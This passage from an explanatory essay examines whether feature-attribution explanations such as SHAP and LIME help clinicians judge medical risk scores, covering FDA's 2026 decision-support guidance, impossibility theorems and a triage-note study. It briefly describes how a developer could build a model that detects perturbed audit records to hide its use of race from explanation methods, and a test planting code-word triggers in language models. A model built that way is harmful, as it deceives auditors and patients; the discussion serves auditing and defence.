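Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the version issued on 29 January, which gives four criteria for the exemption. Software that analyses medical images or signals cannot qualify, which rules out the X-ray, MRI and ultrasound systems in the image experiments. The software must also work from medical information, support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

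Software that gives one specific output normally counts as a device. However, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a score that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA would still regulate the same score if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

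FDA excludes urgent decisions because, it says, clinicians would not have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and automation bias increases under time pressure. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA has still not defined which decisions are time-critical. The model that Brown and colleagues explained to clinicians predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, so it would probably need FDA oversight however good its explanations were.

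For other software, the FDA recommends that developers give clinicians several kinds of information. The table compares these with what a chart of input contributions shows.

| Information FDA recommends | Does a chart of contributions provide it? |
|---|---|
| The inputs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be | Only the names of the inputs it displays |
| How the developer built the algorithm, and from which patients' data | No |
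| Results of validation studies, including subgroups with untested or highly variable performance | No |
| Missing, corrupted or unexpected values for this patient | Only if it also displays the recorded values |
| How the logic applied to this patient | Yes, if the chart describes the model accurately |

One of FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the review criterion because it does not disclose its inputs adequately, describe the development data in enough detail (by ethnicity and breast density, for instance), or show the key variables behind its recommendations. A SHAP chart would fix the last problem and perhaps part of the first.

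The chart would still not show how predicted risk compares with observed risk in a subgroup. FDA's recommendation about subgroups comes closer to covering this comparison, but a developer could apparently follow it by reporting that performance differs in a subgroup, without stating whether the scores there are too high or too low.

The legal test also depends on what the developer intends the software to enable, not on how often clinicians catch its errors. FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but its recommendations are not binding, and developers may use other approaches.

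### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

A chart can show how a model scored a patient only if it describes the model accurately, and different methods often explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-one had seen methods differ on which inputs mattered most, their order, or whether an input raised or lowered the prediction.

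The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They used models of reoffending and credit risk, and models that classified news articles and photographs. None of the data was clinical, but the reoffending and credit models, like clinical risk scores, work from a list of facts about a person.

For a neural network with seven inputs about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods gave negatively correlated rankings in several cases, meaning that one method tended to rank low the inputs that the other ranked high. Disagreement was generally stronger for the credit data, which had 20 inputs. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simpler model.

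Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Suppose, as before, that each emergency visit adds 0.3 to the log-odds. A patient with no visits has a Shapley value of −0.3 for this input, because the average patient has made one visit. A gradient method, which measures how the prediction would change if the input increased slightly, gives +0.3. Both values are correct, but a doctor who sees only a bar pointing left or right could easily mistake one for the other.

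When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to researchers and data scientists, in 86% of responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to resolve the conflict. A doctor usually sees only one explanation, and so can't tell that another method would have given a different one.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would make the choice of method matter less, but even if the methods agreed and described the model accurately, the model could still be wrong about the patient.

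### When a contribution cannot answer the doctor's question

A doctor who doubts an input wants to know how the prediction would change if that input were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the contributions an explanation assigns to each input often cannot be used to predict this.

Their main theorem applies to methods with two properties. First, the contributions must add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline prediction. Second, if a model adds together a separate effect for each input, each input must get the same contribution it would get if its effect were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

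The theorem also has conditions on the input, the baseline and the model:

- The input can vary continuously around the patient's value. The researchers say that a similar proof would work for an input with more than a few separate values.
- The baseline includes some values outside the range of changes that interest the user.
- The model belongs to a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient's value with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

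Suppose that a user wants to know whether a prediction rises or falls as an input increases, and applies some rule to the contributions to decide. Let sensitivity be the rate at which the rule is guaranteed to recognise a rising model, and specificity the rate at which it is guaranteed to recognise a falling one. Under these conditions,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A rule guaranteed to recognise 80% of rising models can be guaranteed to recognise at most 20% of falling ones. Guessing "rising" 80% of the time without looking at the explanation would do just as well.

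The table illustrates why, using two hypothetical models' predictions for a patient who has a recorded body mass index (BMI) of 32 and matches the baseline patient on every other input.

| BMI | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (baseline patient) | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 16% | 24% |
| 32 (recorded value) | 20% | 20% |
| 34 | 24% | 16% |

BMI contributes +10 percentage points in both models, because both predictions rise from 10% to 20% between the baseline and the patient. Suppose the doctor weighs the patient again and finds that the BMI is really 30. Model A's prediction should fall to 16%, while Model B's should rise to 24%. If the doctor assumes that each of the seven BMI points above the baseline adds the same amount, as she could for the under-reported bowel symptoms, she gets about 17% in both cases, which is nearly right for Model A but far too low for Model B.

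The theorem describes the worst case and does not cover linear models, which most methods describe correctly, so it does not mean that every SHAP chart is useless. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found problems in more typical cases. For one simple family of curves, they proved that at least a quarter of the time, the sign of an input's contribution does not match the direction the model's output moves when that input increases slightly.

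They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, changed one input at a time, and compared the actual changes in the predictions with the changes expected from the contributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and gradient methods could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

The researchers recommend running the model repeatedly with different inputs, as obstetricians could with the VBAC calculator. For the patient above, entering a BMI of 30 would give the right figure for either model.

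### Correlated and concealed inputs

Rerunning the model shows how the current version behaves, but another equally accurate model may rely on different inputs. For example, patients with many emergency visits also tend to have many hospital admissions, so one model might rely mostly on visits and another on admissions.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, with correlated inputs like these, no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change from one model to the other, so a ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of them or leave visits and admissions unranked relative to each other. A doctor who has learned to discount the bar for emergency visits might find after an update that much of its length has moved to the bar for admissions, even though most patients' scores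 have barely changed.

A developer can also conceal an input deliberately. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues showing that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated to make a biased model look fair. Both methods test the model on altered records, many of which describe unlikely patients, such as a 30-year-old with the medical history of a 90-year-old. A developer could build a model that detects such records and ignores race when scoring them, but uses race for real patients. The chart would then show little or no contribution from race.

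That would take deliberate effort, and a hospital has simpler problems to worry about. But because it is possible, a small bar for race is weak evidence that a supplier's model ignores race. An auditor could check by changing only race in real patients' records and seeing whether the scores change.

### Distracting sentences in triage notes

Researchers can test explanations more directly if they decide in advance what should drive a prediction. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) generated 300 emergency department notes and had language models classify each patient as needing immediate, urgent or non-urgent care. These models return a probability for each option without writing out their reasoning.

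Each note contained one or two sentences with the decisive clinical facts, such as very low blood pressure, and two sentences of neutral history. A third of the notes also contained an alarming but irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that the patient's family was extremely worried. Delaunay used four methods to rank the words in the notes by their influence on the smallest model. If a note's decisive sentences contained eight words, for example, Delaunay checked how many of the eight top-ranked words came from those sentences.

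| Share of top-ranked words | Explanation methods | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| From the decisive clinical sentences | 48–56% | About 33% |
| From the distracting sentence, in notes that had one | 12–19% | 25–26% |

The explanations were clearly better than chance at identifying the clinical facts, and they mostly excluded the distractions. Still, about half of the top-ranked words came from other parts of the notes. One note described a woman having a continuous seizure, with signs of shock. Kernel SHAP gave "seizing" a contribution of 0.27, but it also gave 0.22 to "emergency", from the phrase "emergency department", and only 0.09 to "clammy", one of the signs of shock.

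The table covers only notes that the small model classified correctly. Across all 300 notes, the small model was right 64% of the time, and the larger models at least 97%. When the small model was wrong, it had usually rated an urgent patient as needing immediate care. It could have picked out the right symptom but given it too much weight, which would produce a sensible explanation for a wrong answer.

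When Delaunay included the wrong answers, between 49% and 55% of the top-ranked words for three of the methods came from the decisive sentences, almost the same as for correct answers alone. This suggests that a reader could not have told which answers were wrong from the quality of the highlighted words. The evidence is limited because Delaunay explained the predictions for only 100 texts, not all of them triage notes, and no clinician took part.

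In another test, Delaunay instructed the models to treat a routine note as an emergency if it contained any one of three code words, and the note contained all three. In the 28 cases where the models followed the instruction, Kernel SHAP always ranked the three code words at the top, while LIME found only 57% of them. So a good method can reveal what drives a prediction, at least when the cause is the presence or absence of a few words. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover such inputs, because they have only two values.

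Averages like these can hide poor explanations for a subgroup, just as good overall calibration can hide poor calibration within a subgroup. Suppose a method describes the model correctly for 70% of patients in a subgroup and 95% of everyone else. If the subgroup is a tenth of all patients, the overall figure is 92.5%. Doctors would then have the least reliable explanations for the patients whose scores they most doubted.

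### Plausible reasons for a wrong prediction

Even a perfectly accurate explanation helps a doctor spot errors only if wrong predictions tend to have less plausible explanations. Suppose 80% of a model's predictions are right, and the explanation looks plausible for 80% of the right predictions and 70% of the wrong ones. A doctor who sees a plausible explanation should become only slightly more confident, because the chance that the prediction is right rises from 80% to about 82%. In a subgroup where half the predictions are wrong, it rises from 50% to about 53%.

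People can easily give a plausible explanation too much weight. One data scientist told Krishna and colleagues about two explanations for a refused loan, one showing a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and the other showing it counting against. The data scientist thought the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not the second, even though the prediction and its chance of being right were the same in both cases.

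A list of details from the patient's history, like those shown with the antidepressant recommendations, can also make wrong advice look plausible. Each item may be true and medically relevant, but the model may have given it too much or too little weight, or the list may leave out something important.

Doctors may also judge a score by whether race appears in the explanation. A doctor who distrusted any explanation that included race would have rejected the better-calibrated colorectal cancer model and accepted the biased care management algorithm, which did not use race.

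### Whether to use explanations for individual patients

One response to these problems is to stop using explanations for decisions about individual patients and judge each score by its performance in validation studies, including within subgroups. Yan and colleagues note that some researchers think accuracy should take precedence over interpretability in clinical AI. Yan and colleagues are more concerned that clinicians cannot check whether an unexplained prediction reflects sound physiology or a quirk of the data.

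The case against relying on explanations is strong when a score is miscalibrated in a subgroup, because a validation study can measure the direction and size of the error without explaining any individual predictions.

The case against explanations is weaker when a doctor doubts one recorded fact about one patient. For example, a validation study cannot reveal that a man's emergency visits were for shelter, but an explanation can at least show the doctor that the visits affect his score, which gives her a reason to rerun the model without them.

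**Developers can use explanations to improve a model.** Yan and colleagues did this with their model for predicting falls. They trained a random survival forest, a complex model made of many decision trees, and used SHAP to see which patterns it had found. Dropping 22 of the 58 inputs from their simpler model made no significant difference to how well it ranked patients by risk. When they also added curved effects and the combined effects of pairs of inputs, its C-index, which measures this ranking, rose from 0.805 to 0.815, close to the forest's 0.820.

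SHAP also showed that some inputs, including a previous stroke and antipsychotic drugs, contributed differently to the predicted risk of falling in people under and over 65. A doctor would struggle to find this kind of difference by looking at one patient at a time. A developer can look for it in thousands of records, test whether allowing for it improves the predictions, and change the model. Clinicians then get a better score without having to interpret a chart.

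But developers can miss subgroup errors too. Only 891 of the 245,614 patients identified as Black. Yan and colleagues set aside a fifth of patients to test the model, so the test set would have included about 180 Black patients, too few to measure calibration precisely. Overall calibration improved only slightly, with the calibration slope going from 1.063 to 0.950, where 1 means predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious.

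Clinicians want explanations of risk scores because an explanation can help a doctor tell a patient why they are at risk, or notice an error in the record. But the clinicians who tested CORONET often followed its wrong advice even when it came with the kind of explanation most of them had wanted.

Clinicians may not need feature contributions for some of what they want. A plain list of the recorded inputs, with missing and unusual values marked, would help a doctor find an error in the record, and it would not depend on the choice between SHAP and LIME. The FDA already recommends giving clinicians this kind of information.

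**Some models need no separate explanation.** If a model adds up a few inputs with fixed weights, anyone can see exactly how it reached a score, so the chart cannot misrepresent the calculation. This kind of model is the best option for a doctor who knows the true value of a badly measured input.

A model that is transparent in principle can also be hard to use at the bedside. Yan and colleagues identified their 221 combined effects by dividing patients according to ten inputs, so each input is involved in about 22 effects on average. A doctor who doubted one of those inputs would need a computer to work out the effect of changing it.

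Seeing how a model works may not help people notice its mistakes, either. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which found that supposedly interpretable models could make people less able to detect and correct errors. Obstetricians could find out exactly how much race changed a woman's VBAC score, but to know whether the lower scores were wrong, they still needed data on how many Black and Hispanic women had a successful vaginal birth.
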